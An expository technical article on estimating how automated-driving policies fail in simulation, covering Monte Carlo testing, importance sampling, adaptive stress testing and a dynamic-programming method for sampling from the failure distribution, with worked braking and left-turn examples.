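# Estimating the distribution over failures of a driving policy with approximate dynamic programming

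## Testing a driving policy in simulation

A driving policy is the software that uses what an automated vehicle senses to choose its next action, such as steering, braking, pulling out or waiting. Before a company puts a policy on the road, and again after every update, someone has to find out when it crashes. Road tests are slow and put people at risk. It is also impossible to prove that a policy never crashes, because another driver can cause a collision whatever the policy does. Much of the testing therefore happens in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody.

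Testers can use a simulator to search for one crash, or they can try to estimate the probability distribution over all the ways the policy crashes. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) took the second approach in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*. They computed the probability of a crash from each state of a simulated traffic scene, then used those probabilities to generate crashes from any starting arrangement of the vehicles from which a crash is possible. Their method builds on older ideas from rare-event statistics and dynamic programming.

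### A left turn across traffic

A car on a side road reaches a T-junction and has to turn left onto a two-lane road. A second car is already on that road and has right of way. The first car may or may not have time to cross in front of it.

The policy under test is the software that drives the turning car, and it stays fixed while the tester studies its failures. Corso and colleagues used a simple policy that combines the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula, with a rule for junctions. They set the desired speed to 29 metres per second and the minimum gap to 5 metres. Under the junction rule, a car without right of way computes how long it needs to cross and when each other car will enter and leave the junction. If another car would be in the junction at the crossing time, the turning car brakes as though a stationary vehicle stood there; otherwise it goes. The testing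 method treats the policy as a black box, observing only how the car behaves.

The state $s$ is everything the simulator needs to continue from a given moment. Here it holds each car's position along the lane, speed, lane, and whether its turn signal is on. A disturbance $x$ is a random input that the tester can control, such as an error in a sensor reading or a change in the weather. In this scene, a disturbance is a departure by the other car from its expected driving, and the simulator applies one of seven disturbances at every time step of 0.18 seconds.

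| Disturbance to the other car | Change in acceleration | Probability per time step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.976 |
| Medium slowdown | −1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Major slowdown | −3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Medium speedup | +1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Major speedup | +3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Turn signal switches on or off | none | 0.001 |
| Intention to turn changes | none | 0.001 |

The right-hand column is the disturbance model, $p(x \mid s)$, which gives the assumed probability of each disturbance in each state. In this scene the probabilities are the same in every state. Corso and colleagues had no driving data to fit them to, so they set the values by hand and made larger disturbances rarer. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, instead trained models of human drivers on recordings of highway traffic. Every probability that a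 tester computes afterwards depends on the disturbance model, so a poorly chosen model yields precise results that don't describe real roads.

A starting condition is the state in which a simulation run begins, including the two cars' positions and speeds. A rollout is one run from a starting condition to an end state. Some end states are harmless, and the rest make up the failure set, $E$. In this scene, $E$ contains every state in which the turning car has collided with another vehicle.

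Corso and colleagues also assume that chance enters the simulator only through the disturbances, so that a state and a disturbance together fix the next state. Given a starting condition, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ (the sequence of states and disturbances in a rollout of $N$ steps) is then a plain product:

$$p(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(x_t \mid s_{t-1}).$$

With the probabilities in the table, about half of all five-second stretches contain no disturbance ($0.976^{28} \approx 0.51$), and most rollouts are uneventful. In one crash shown in the paper, the other car accelerates early in the run, after the policy has computed that the turning car can cross ahead of it.

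### Monte Carlo testing and its cost

The obvious way to measure how often the policy fails is Monte Carlo testing: run many rollouts with disturbances drawn from the disturbance model, and count the failures. If $m$ is the true probability that a rollout ends in failure, the estimate from $n$ rollouts is

$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\tau_i \text{ ends in } E\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

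This estimate is right on average, whatever the policy. The trouble is its scatter. Each rollout contributes a 1 with probability $m$ and a 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of $m(1-m)$, and the average of $n$ independent rollouts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m(1-m)/n}$. An error of 0.001 is harmless if $m$ is 0.3 and makes the estimate worthless if $m$ is one in a million, so the sensible yardstick is the error divided by $m$. That relative error is $\sqrt{(1-m)/(nm)}$. Setting it equal to a target $e$ and solving for $n$ gives the requirement that Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, state for driving tests:

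$$n \gtrsim \frac{1-m}{m\,e^2}.$$

For small $m$ this gives $nm \approx 1/e^2$, so a tester who wants a 10% error has to keep testing until about 100 failures occur.

Monte Carlo testing needs many rollouts even for a policy that fails fairly often. In the 2020 two-car scene, 1,000 rollouts gave a failure rate of 0.008, plus or minus 0.003. The relative error is more than a third, about what the formula predicts. By the same formula, reducing it to 10% would take about 12,400 rollouts.

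Vehicles now on public roads fail far less often than that. Waymo, which runs a ride-hailing service in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, or roughly one per 100 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's comparison with human drivers implies about three of these serious crashes in total, so even this fleet's mileage leaves a relative error near 60% on the serious-crash rate, the most important figure. The total and the relative error are calculated here from Waymo's data.

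A rollout lasting a few seconds covers perhaps a tenth of a mile. At one serious crash per 100 million miles, the probability that a rollout fails is about $10^{-9}$. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since a left turn across traffic is surely more dangerous than an average tenth of a mile. With $m = 10^{-9}$ and $e = 0.1$, the formula gives about $10^{11}$ rollouts. At seven seconds each, they add up to about 22,000 years of simulated driving.

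Even with $10^{11}$ rollouts, the typical relative error is 10%, and about one estimate in three would miss by more. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) also requires that the error exceed $e$ with probability at most $\delta$, which gives $n \geq (1-m)/(m\,\delta\,e^2)$. With $\delta$ at 5%, the same 10% error takes twenty times as many rollouts. This bound is conservative because it comes from an inequality that holds for any distribution. The usual normal approximation gives a factor of about four, which still means about $4 \times 10^{11}$ rollouts.

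A tester who stops early usually sees no failures and gets an estimate of exactly zero, as *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out. If the failure probability $m$ is $10^{-9}$, a million rollouts produce no failure 99.9% of the time. Seeing no failures in that many rollouts does little to show whether the true rate is one in a billion or one in ten million. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, with a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay on its feet. After 300,000 episodes of training, its controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers who stopped after ten thousand episodes would most likely have seen no falls.

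### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate for that change. It was used in driving tests some years before the work on failure distributions. For instance, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to lane changes by other drivers.

The tester replaces the disturbance model with a proposal policy, $\pi(x \mid s)$, a rule that draws dangerous disturbances more often than they would really occur. A raw count of failures would now be far too high. So each failure enters the average with an importance weight, the probability of its trajectory under the disturbance model divided by its probability under the proposal policy:

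$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau_i \text{ ends in } E\}, \qquad w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_{t-1})}{\pi(x_t \mid s_{t-1})}.$$

If the proposal policy produces a trajectory 100 times as often as the disturbance model does, that trajectory gets a weight of 1/100, so the two factors cancel on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal policy that gives some probability to every failing trajectory the disturbance model allows. This condition is needed because weighting cannot correct for failures that are never sampled.

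A made-up example shows how much a proposal policy can reduce the number of rollouts needed. Suppose the turning car crashes if and only if the other car makes a major speedup at one particular time step. Then $m$ is 0.001, and Monte Carlo testing needs about 100,000 rollouts for a 10% relative error. Now suppose the proposal policy chooses the major speedup at that step half the time and keeps the original probabilities at every other step. Half the rollouts then crash, each with a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is still 0.001 on average. But the relative error drops to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 rollouts are enough for a 10% error. If the proposal policy chooses the speedup every time, each rollout crashes with a weight of 0.001, and a single rollout gives the right answer.

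In general, the ideal proposal policy generates only failing trajectories, in proportion to their probability under the disturbance model, and every weight then equals $m$. As O'Kelly and colleagues note, nobody can write this policy down directly, because that requires knowing $m$, the number the tester wants to estimate. Practical methods try to approximate this policy.

Importance sampling can also give badly wrong estimates. A proposal policy that picks among the seven disturbances with equal probability will produce plenty of crashes, but nearly all of them will involve a second car moving erratically in a way no driver would. A more plausible crash, with one medium speedup followed by 27 undisturbed steps, has a probability of about 0.005 under the disturbance model. Its probability under the uniform policy is $7^{-28}$, so its weight is around $10^{21}$ (calculated from the table),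 and a tester will almost certainly never draw it. The estimate is still correct on average over enough repetitions, but in practice it comes out much too low. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) accordingly treats large importance weights as a sign of a poor proposal.

Importance sampling is still used. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, published in 2026 by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, explains the technique with the example of a car following another too closely when the leader brakes. DNV sensibly cautions that the resulting guarantee holds only if the simulator resembles the real system well enough and the assumed operating conditions are appropriate.

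One common way to find a proposal policy is the cross-entropy method. The tester picks a family of sampling distributions with adjustable parameters, draws a batch of rollouts from the current distribution, and ranks them by how near they came to failure, for example by the shortest time to collision. The tester then keeps the worst few per cent and refits the parameters to make similar rollouts more likely, using importance weights to correct for sampling from the current distribution. This repeats until the worst rollouts are failures. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used this method on a simulated highway and obtained 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as with Monte Carlo testing. The chosen family of distributions limits how good the result can be, and the refitting works only if the first batches contain near misses.

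### Dynamic programming

The cross-entropy method learns from whole rollouts, run forward from the start. Dynamic programming instead works backward from the final states, where the quantity of interest is known, and computes it for each earlier state from its values in the states that can come next.

For crashes, the quantity is the failure probability $v(s)$, the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in failure. A collision has the value 1 and a safe ending has the value 0. Now imagine a state B in which the cars are so placed that any speedup by the other car causes a collision at the next step, while anything else ends safely. The two speedups have a combined probability of 0.011, so $v(\mathrm{B}) = 0.011$. Go back one step to a state A. With no disturbance, A leads to B; a speedup leads to a state from which a collision is certain; the remaining disturbances lead to safety.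 Then

$$v(\mathrm{A}) = 0.976 \times 0.011 + 0.011 \times 1 \approx 0.022.$$

The example is invented, apart from the table's probabilities, but the procedure is real, and the general form of this sum is called the Bellman equation. The calculation needed no rollouts. The value of B doesn't depend on how the cars got there, so the same value can be reused for every other state that leads to B. A sampling method that works on complete sequences of disturbances can't reuse values this way, and seven disturbances over 28 steps allow about $5 \times 10^{23}$ sequences.

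Dynamic programming requires a simulator that lets the tester place the cars in any state and advance by a single step, whereas the cross-entropy method needs only complete rollouts and a score for each. A bigger problem is that positions and speeds vary continuously, so an exact table of $v(s)$ would have infinitely many entries. Approximate dynamic programming replaces the table with a grid or a fitted function. This works for two cars, but each added vehicle multiplies the number of grid cells.

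### What a tester can ask

The choice among these tools depends on the tester's question, and the survey by Corso and colleagues distinguishes three. The first is whether the policy can fail at all. The search for any failure is called falsification, and a single crashing rollout is enough to answer this question, however improbable the rollout is. The second is which failure is most likely, meaning which failing trajectory has the highest probability under the disturbance model. The third is how probable failure is, which requires an estimate of $m$ and matters most to regulators and certifiers. The lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (February 2025) repeat all three questions. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, which Corso later co-wrote with Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both falsification and the estimation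 of failure probability.

The 2020 work on the left turn adds a fourth question, which is how the failures are distributed. With an answer, an engineer could see how much of the total risk comes from, say, other drivers who speed up and how much from misleading turn signals. The answer would also provide the perfect proposal policy for importance sampling, because sampling from the distribution over failures makes every weight equal to $m$.

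## One failure or the distribution over all failures

The failure distribution is the probability distribution over trajectories, given that the trajectory ends in failure. In their 2020 work on the left turn, Corso and colleagues define it as

$$f(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ ends in } E\}\;p(\tau)}{P(\text{failure})},$$

where the denominator is $m$, the probability that a rollout fails. The indicator gives every harmless trajectory a probability of zero, and division by $m$ makes the probabilities of the failing ones add up to 1. Their proportions stay the same. If one crash is twice as probable as another under the disturbance model, it is also twice as probable under $f$.

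### A braking example

An invented example is small enough to check by hand. The policy under test drives a car that follows another with a gap of 2 units. A run lasts three time steps. At each step the car ahead brakes with probability 0.1, each braking closes the gap by 1, and nothing widens it again. The run ends in a crash as soon as the gap reaches 0. Three sequences lead to a crash:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Probability | Share of failure probability |
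|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Brakes | (crash has happened) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 36% |
| Brakes | Does not brake | Brakes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 32% |
| Does not brake | Brakes | Brakes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 32% |

The probabilities sum to 0.028, which is the failure rate. The last column is the failure distribution. Finding any one of the three rows would complete falsification, and a search for the most likely failure would return the first row.

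That row holds only 36% of the failure probability, so a search that returns only that row misses the other 64%. In longer runs, a single trajectory accounts for even less. Suppose the turning car in the left-turn scene crashes if the other car makes a medium speedup in any of the first ten of 28 steps. The probability of a crash is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.096. The most likely crash contains one medium speedup and 27 undisturbed steps. Its probability is $0.01 \times 0.976^{27}$, or about 0.005, which is roughly 5% of the failure probability.

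But these percentages exaggerate what an engineer would miss. In all three rows of the table, the car ahead brakes twice, and in the left-turn case, all the crashes follow an early speedup. An engineer would treat each set as one failure mode, a group of failures that happen in the same way, and a single example might be enough to explain it.

The omission matters more when there are several modes. The probability of a mode is the sum of the probabilities of all the failures in it, and a search for the most likely failure does not compute that sum. Suppose the turning car crashes if the other car makes a medium speedup at one particular step, or if the other car's turn signal switches at any of 20 steps. With the disturbance probabilities of the left-turn scene, the speedup crash has a probability of 0.01. Each turn-signal crash is a tenth as probable, but the 20 of them have a total probability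 of about 0.02. The speedup is the most likely single failure, but about two-thirds of the crashes involve the turn signal and would remain if an engineer fixed only the speedup.

The failure distribution $f$ doesn't give the failure rate $m$ on its own, so a regulator who wants to know how often the policy crashes needs both. If the car ahead braked with probability 0.01 per step instead of 0.1, crashes would be about 94 times rarer, but each row of the table would still hold about a third of them. However, a tester who can compute $f$ exactly for a single crash can find $m$ by dividing the crash's probability under the disturbance model by its probability under $f$, as in $0.01 / 0.357 = 0.028$.

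The definition also treats all states in $E$ equally, regardless of severity, so a scraped bumper counts as much as a fatal collision unless the tester excludes scraped bumpers from $E$.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe it in detail in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and apply it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. They searched for the most probable ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close despite the warnings.

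They treat the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Here the decision-maker is an adversary and its actions are disturbances. The policy under test is simply part of the simulator. At each step the adversary observes the state $s$ and picks a disturbance $x$, the simulator advances, and the adversary receives a reward:

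$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus. The miss distance $d$ measures how close a harmless run came to failure, for instance by the smallest gap between two vehicles. This term lets the adversary learn from near misses before it has caused a crash. Because logarithms turn products into sums, adding up $\log p(x \mid s)$ over a run gives $\log p(\tau)$. Among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely.

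The bonus for a crash has to be large enough that a crash scores higher than a run without one. In the braking example, the logarithm of 0.1 is −2.30 and that of 0.9 is −0.11. Two immediate brakings score −4.61, and each of the other two crashes scores −4.71. A run without any braking scores −0.32 and loses another 2 for the remaining gap, for a total of −2.32. Without a bonus, the adversary would therefore score highest by never making the car ahead brake. A bonus of 10 raises the best crash to 5.39. For this reason Lee and colleagues want a wide difference between bonus and penalty, so that the adversary first finds a failure and only then tries to make it more probable. Later versions keep this structure. The reward in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), for example, includes a constant penalty for runs without a failure and an optional heuristic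 that ranks those runs.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms can train the adversary. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of disturbance sequences from the starting condition. At each branch the algorithm follows the disturbance with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward that has followed this choice so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much the algorithm explores. The second term favours disturbances that it has rarely tried. When the algorithm reaches the edge of the tree, it completes the run with random disturbances and updates the averages along the path.

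This search works even when the simulator's state can't be set directly. The ACAS X prototype came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so Lee and colleagues controlled the simulation through the seeds of its random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to an earlier point by replaying the run from the start. Dynamic programming can't be used with such a simulator because it has to start from arbitrary states.

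A search for the highest reward tends to keep finding the same kind of crash. Barring ties, only one trajectory has the highest probability, and a perfect search would return it every time. Imperfect searches have the same tendency. Tree search increasingly visits branches that have given high rewards, and after finding a first crash it spends all its remaining effort on making that crash more probable. Asking for the 25 best crashes doesn't help much when disturbances vary continuously, as accelerations and sensor errors do, because slight variations on the best crash score almost as well and crowd out other kinds.

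### Rewards for novelty and for fault

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran into this problem at a simulated pedestrian crossing. The intelligent driver model drove the cars, and the adversary controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the noise in the cars' sensors. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, a failure meant that the leading car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. The team asked for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian caused the failure by getting too close to the leading car, typically after that car had stopped well ahead of the crossing and could do nothing to avoid it.

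The team then paid the adversary for novelty. To compare two crashes, they cut each path into the same number of segments, took the centre of each segment, and averaged the distances between corresponding centres. A new crash earned a reward in proportion to its average distance from the best crashes found so far. With the same number of search iterations, the 25 failures now fell into three types:

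| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The original reward's result of 25 out of 25 is enough to show the tendency, though only in one scene. The counts in the right-hand column are not estimates of how often each type of failure happens, because the team set the size of the novelty reward by hand and a different size would have produced a different mix. Failures caused by pedestrians might account for 99% of the failure probability in this scene, or 10%, and an engineer could not tell which from the search.

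Corso and colleagues separately changed the reward so that a collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. These formal driving rules specify safe distances and the proper response once a situation becomes dangerous. They tested the change with a single pedestrian and drew 1,000 runs from each trained adversary. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

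This second change is also useful outside adaptive stress testing, because it alters the failure set $E$ but not the probabilities. A tester could use it to estimate the failure distribution over collisions that were the car's fault. The state would then have to record how long the car had been breaking the rules, which depends on the earlier part of the run, and dynamic programming needs more computation when the state is larger.

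### Diverse failures and representative failures

A year later, Corso and colleagues cited the narrowness of adaptive stress testing as a reason to estimate the failure distribution instead. Other researchers have also moved from finding single failures to finding large sets of them, but they don't always target the same distribution. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) presents WOGAN, an algorithm that trains a generative neural network to produce many different failing inputs. Its target is the uniform distribution over all failing inputs, so an implausible failure should come up as often as a plausible one.

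In the braking example, a uniform sample of failures would differ little from $f$, with each sequence making up a third of the sample instead of 36%, 32% and 32%. The difference would be much larger in the left-turn scene. There are far more ways to disturb most of the 28 steps than to disturb one or two, so almost all the crashes in a uniform sample would involve wildly erratic driving. Varied failures help engineers trace the causes of a fault, which is WOGAN's stated purpose, but they don't help anyone decide which fault causes the most crashes on the road.

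Slides from the University of Illinois (2023) also argue for sampling rather than optimisation, and report that 17% of failures were worse than the worst case that optimisation had predicted. The method in the slides balances the likelihood of a failure against its severity, so its target also differs from $f$, which depends on likelihood alone.

A search for likely failures, such as adaptive stress testing, can also serve as the first stage of a sampling method. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino train a policy that captures the peaks of the failure distribution. They build a proposal distribution from that policy and use importance weights to correct for sampling from it. A failure mode not found during training may still be missing from the sample.

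We can sample from $f$ without knowing $m$, because any two failing runs have the same relative probability under $f$ as under the disturbance model. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one failing run, changes some of its disturbances at random, and simulates the result. If the new run is harmless, the algorithm keeps the old one. If the new run also fails, the algorithm always moves to it when its probability $p(\tau)$ is higher than that of the old run, and sometimes when it is lower. After enough repetitions, the runs it visits follow the failure distribution. The algorithm has difficulty moving from one failure mode to another when every small change to a failing run makes it harmless.

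The JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) treated finding rare failures and estimating their probability as separate steps, using optimisation for the first and Markov chain Monte Carlo for the second. Its example was a controller that has to keep two aircraft from colliding despite errors in its observations. The methods came from a textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues, which MIT Press plans to publish around 10 November 2026. Stanford students similarly look for the most likely failure of three systems in *Project 1* and estimate failure probabilities in *Project 2*.

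Even with a perfect sample of crashes from $f$, someone still has to work out what they have in common. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* includes a technique that uses genetic programming, which recombines and selects candidate formulas, to find a logical description of disturbances that cause failures. An engineer can read such a description more easily than a list of accelerations.

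### When one failure is enough

For much of a policy's development, an engineer needs only one crash, and falsification can find it without a disturbance model. The search by Lee and colleagues returns the sequence of seeds that produced the crash, so the engineer can replay it.

The braking example supports this argument. Suppose the search returns only the two immediate brakings. The engineer concludes that the car follows too closely and increases the gap from 2 to 3. Now only three brakings in a row cause a crash, with a probability of 0.001. The example accounted for 36% of the failure probability, but the repair it led to removes 96%. If the engineer had instead patched the policy for that exact sequence, the other two crashes, with a combined probability of 0.018, would remain.

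The case for searching for a single failure is stronger when the policy is updated often. The failure distribution is specific to one policy, so a repair changes it. After the gap increases to 3, none of the three original sequences ends in a crash by itself, and the tester has to compute $f$ again. Replaying a stored crash on the new version takes only one rollout. Lee and colleagues also describe a differential form of adaptive stress testing, which runs two simulators in parallel and searches for the most likely failure that occurs in one system but not the other. A developer can use it to check whether an update has made anything worse.

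Single failures become less informative as the policy improves. A search for failures may then return only unavoidable collisions, which give the engineer nothing to fix. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. By then the team may also know of a dozen failure modes but have time to work on only three, so it needs their probabilities to choose among them.

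### Dependence on the disturbance model

Those probabilities are only as accurate as the disturbance model, but some kinds of error in the model distort $f$ more than others.

A tester can have a badly wrong failure rate and still have a nearly correct failure distribution. Suppose the car ahead really brakes with probability 0.2 per step, twice the assumed value. The three crashes then have probabilities of 0.04, 0.032 and 0.032. Their total rises from 0.028 to 0.104, nearly four times as high, but the first sequence's share rises only from 36% to 38%. Every crash needs exactly two brakings, so doubling the braking probability contributes a factor of four to all three, which cancels in $f$. The share still shifts slightly because the second and third sequences also include a step without braking.

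The cancellation fails when crashes depend on different disturbances. Suppose the following car's sensor drops out with probability 0.005 per step, and a dropout closes the whole gap at once. Braking then accounts for 65% of the failure probability and dropouts for 35%. If the true dropout probability is 0.015, dropouts account for 61% and become the more likely failure mode. Testers can easily make an error of this size when they set the probabilities by hand, as in the left-turn scene.

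Assumptions about timing can matter even more. So far, braking at each step has been independent of braking at earlier steps, but a driver who has begun to brake usually continues. Suppose the probability of braking is still 0.1 after a step without braking but rises to 0.8 after a step with braking. The three crashes, in the order of the table, now have probabilities of 0.08, 0.002 and 0.072. The failure rate rises to 0.154, and the interrupted braking's share of failures falls from 32% to about 1%. A disturbance model of the form $p(x \mid s)$ can represent this dependence if the state records whether the car braked at the previous step. In the left-turn scene, by contrast, a driver who has just sped up is no more likely than any other to speed up again.

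The same errors in $p(x \mid s)$ affect adaptive stress testing, because its reward contains $\log p(x \mid s)$. If the dropout probability is 0.005, the most likely failure is two immediate brakings, which have a probability of 0.01. If the dropout probability is 0.015, the most likely failure is a dropout at the first step. Falsification avoids this problem only because it doesn't distinguish plausible crashes from implausible ones.

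A tester can check part of this dependence without running new simulations. To get the failure distribution under a new disturbance model, the tester multiplies each stored crash's share by $p'(\tau)/p(\tau)$, its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. When the braking probability changes from 0.1 to 0.2, the multiplier is 4 for the first sequence and about 3.6 for the other two, which yields the 38% found above. Repeating the calculation with several plausible disturbance models would show whether the ranking of the failure modes changes. The calculation cannot recover crashes that were too rare under the old model to enter the sample, so the original model should include too many kinds of disturbance rather than too few.

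## The probability of failure as a value function

The failure distribution assigns a probability to every complete trajectory, and even the two-car left turn has far too many trajectories to list. To draw crashes from this distribution, a tester needs a rule that picks each disturbance by looking only at the current state. The rule has to pick the first disturbance many steps before the end of the trajectory, which determines whether it counts as a failure. In 2020, Corso and colleagues gave a short proof that such a rule exists under two premises. Apart from the disturbance model, the rule needs only the failure probability $v(s)$.

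### The two premises

The first premise is the Markov property: the current state contains everything from the past that can still affect the future. The probability of drawing disturbance $x$ in state $s$ and moving to state $s'$ is then

$$p(x, s' \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\;p(s' \mid s, x),$$

with no mention of earlier states. The disturbance model supplies the first factor. The simulator supplies the second, with the policy under test running inside it.

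The other premise is determinism, meaning that all randomness enters through the disturbances. The second factor is therefore 1 for one next state and 0 for all others.

### The Bellman equation

Under these premises the failure probability satisfies

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure state} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is any other end state} \\ \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

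where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ after disturbance $x$. The third line averages the failure probabilities of the possible next states, each weighted by the probability of the disturbance that leads there.

In reinforcement learning terms, $v$ is a value function, which gives the expected total reward from each state onward under a fixed policy. Here the reward is 1 for entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, and the fixed policy is the disturbance model, so the expected reward equals the probability of failure. The adversary in adaptive stress testing looks for the best disturbance in each state, whereas this calculation involves no optimisation. Dynamic programming could also find the most likely failure if the tester replaced the sum in the third line with a maximum, $\max_x p(x \mid s)\,v(s')$.

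The braking example, with a starting gap of 2 and a braking probability of 0.1 at each of three steps, is small enough to solve completely. The state has to contain both the gap and the number of steps left, because a gap of 1 is more dangerous with two steps left than with one.

| State (gap, steps left) | After braking | After no braking | Failure probability $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | crash | safe end | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 |
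| (2, 1) | safe end | safe end | 0 |
| (1, 2) | crash | (1, 1) | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028 |

Each row depends only on values from the rows above it. The last value matches the failure rate found earlier by adding the probabilities of the three crashing sequences. If a maximum replaced the sum, the last value would be 0.01, the probability of the two immediate brakings.

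### The exact proposal policy

Once the tester has $v$, the rule for drawing disturbances is

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

The rule multiplies the normal probability of each disturbance by the failure probability of the state it leads to. Dividing by $v(s)$ makes the results add up to 1, because the Bellman equation defines $v(s)$ as the sum of these products. The formula is an instance of Bayes' theorem, so $\pi(x \mid s)$ is the probability that the next disturbance is $x$, given that the run will end in failure.

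For the first step of the braking example, the rule gives

$$\pi(\text{brake} \mid 2, 3) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.19}{0.028} \approx 0.68.$$

So the sampler makes the car ahead brake with probability 0.68 instead of 0.1. If the car brakes at the first step, the state becomes (1, 2), and the car brakes at the next step with probability $0.1 / 0.19 \approx 0.53$. This probability is below 1 because braking at the last step instead would still cause a crash. If the car doesn't brake at the first step, the state becomes (2, 2). Only two brakings in a row can then cause a crash, so the car brakes with probability 1 at both remaining steps.

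The sequence that brakes twice immediately therefore occurs with probability $0.679 \times 0.526 = 0.357$, which is its 36% share of the failure distribution. The sequence with a pause in the middle has probability $0.679 \times 0.474 = 0.321$, and the one that starts without braking also has probability 0.321, which are their shares of the distribution.

### The proof

The match is not a coincidence of the example. Take any starting condition $s_0$ from which a failure is possible, and let $f^*(\tau)$ be the probability that a rollout of $\pi$ from $s_0$ produces the trajectory $\tau$. When we multiply the rule over all $N$ steps, the disturbance probabilities combine into $p(\tau)$:

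$$f^*(\tau) = p(\tau)\,\prod_{t=1}^{N} \frac{v(s_t)}{v(s_{t-1})}.$$

Suppose first that $\tau$ ends in failure. Every intermediate value of $v$ appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so the product of the fractions collapses like a telescope:

$$\frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_0)} \cdot \frac{v(s_2)}{v(s_1)} \cdots \frac{v(s_N)}{v(s_{N-1})} = \frac{v(s_N)}{v(s_0)} = \frac{1}{v(s_0)}.$$

The last step uses $v(s_N) = 1$, which holds in every failure state, and gives $f^*(\tau) = p(\tau)/v(s_0)$. This is the definition of $f(\tau)$, since $v(s_0)$ is the probability that a run from $s_0$ fails.

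Now suppose that $\tau$ ends without a failure. Then $v(s_N) = 0$, so the trajectory first enters a state with zero failure probability at some step. The rule gives the disturbance that leads there probability zero, so $f^*(\tau) = 0 = f(\tau)$.

With exact values of $v$, every rollout fails. The sampler never draws a disturbance that makes failure impossible, so it never has to discard a run. Each trajectory also has the same importance weight, $v(s_0)$, which is 0.028 in the braking example. The proof covers a fixed starting condition, so a tester who draws the start at random also has to reweight the starts. With approximate values of $v$, some rollouts end without failure and the weights vary.

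Exact sampling requires $v$ in every state a failing run can visit, including $s_0$, and $v(s_0)$ is the failure rate. A tester who has the exact values therefore doesn't need to sample to estimate that rate. The rollouts are still useful as examples of how the policy fails, with each kind of failure appearing in its true proportion. A tester who has only rough values can use them to build a proposal policy, then correct the estimate with importance weights.

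### Working backward from failures

Corso and colleagues say that dynamic programming is good at finding failures because it starts from crashes, whereas Monte Carlo testing provides information about a crash only after one has happened.

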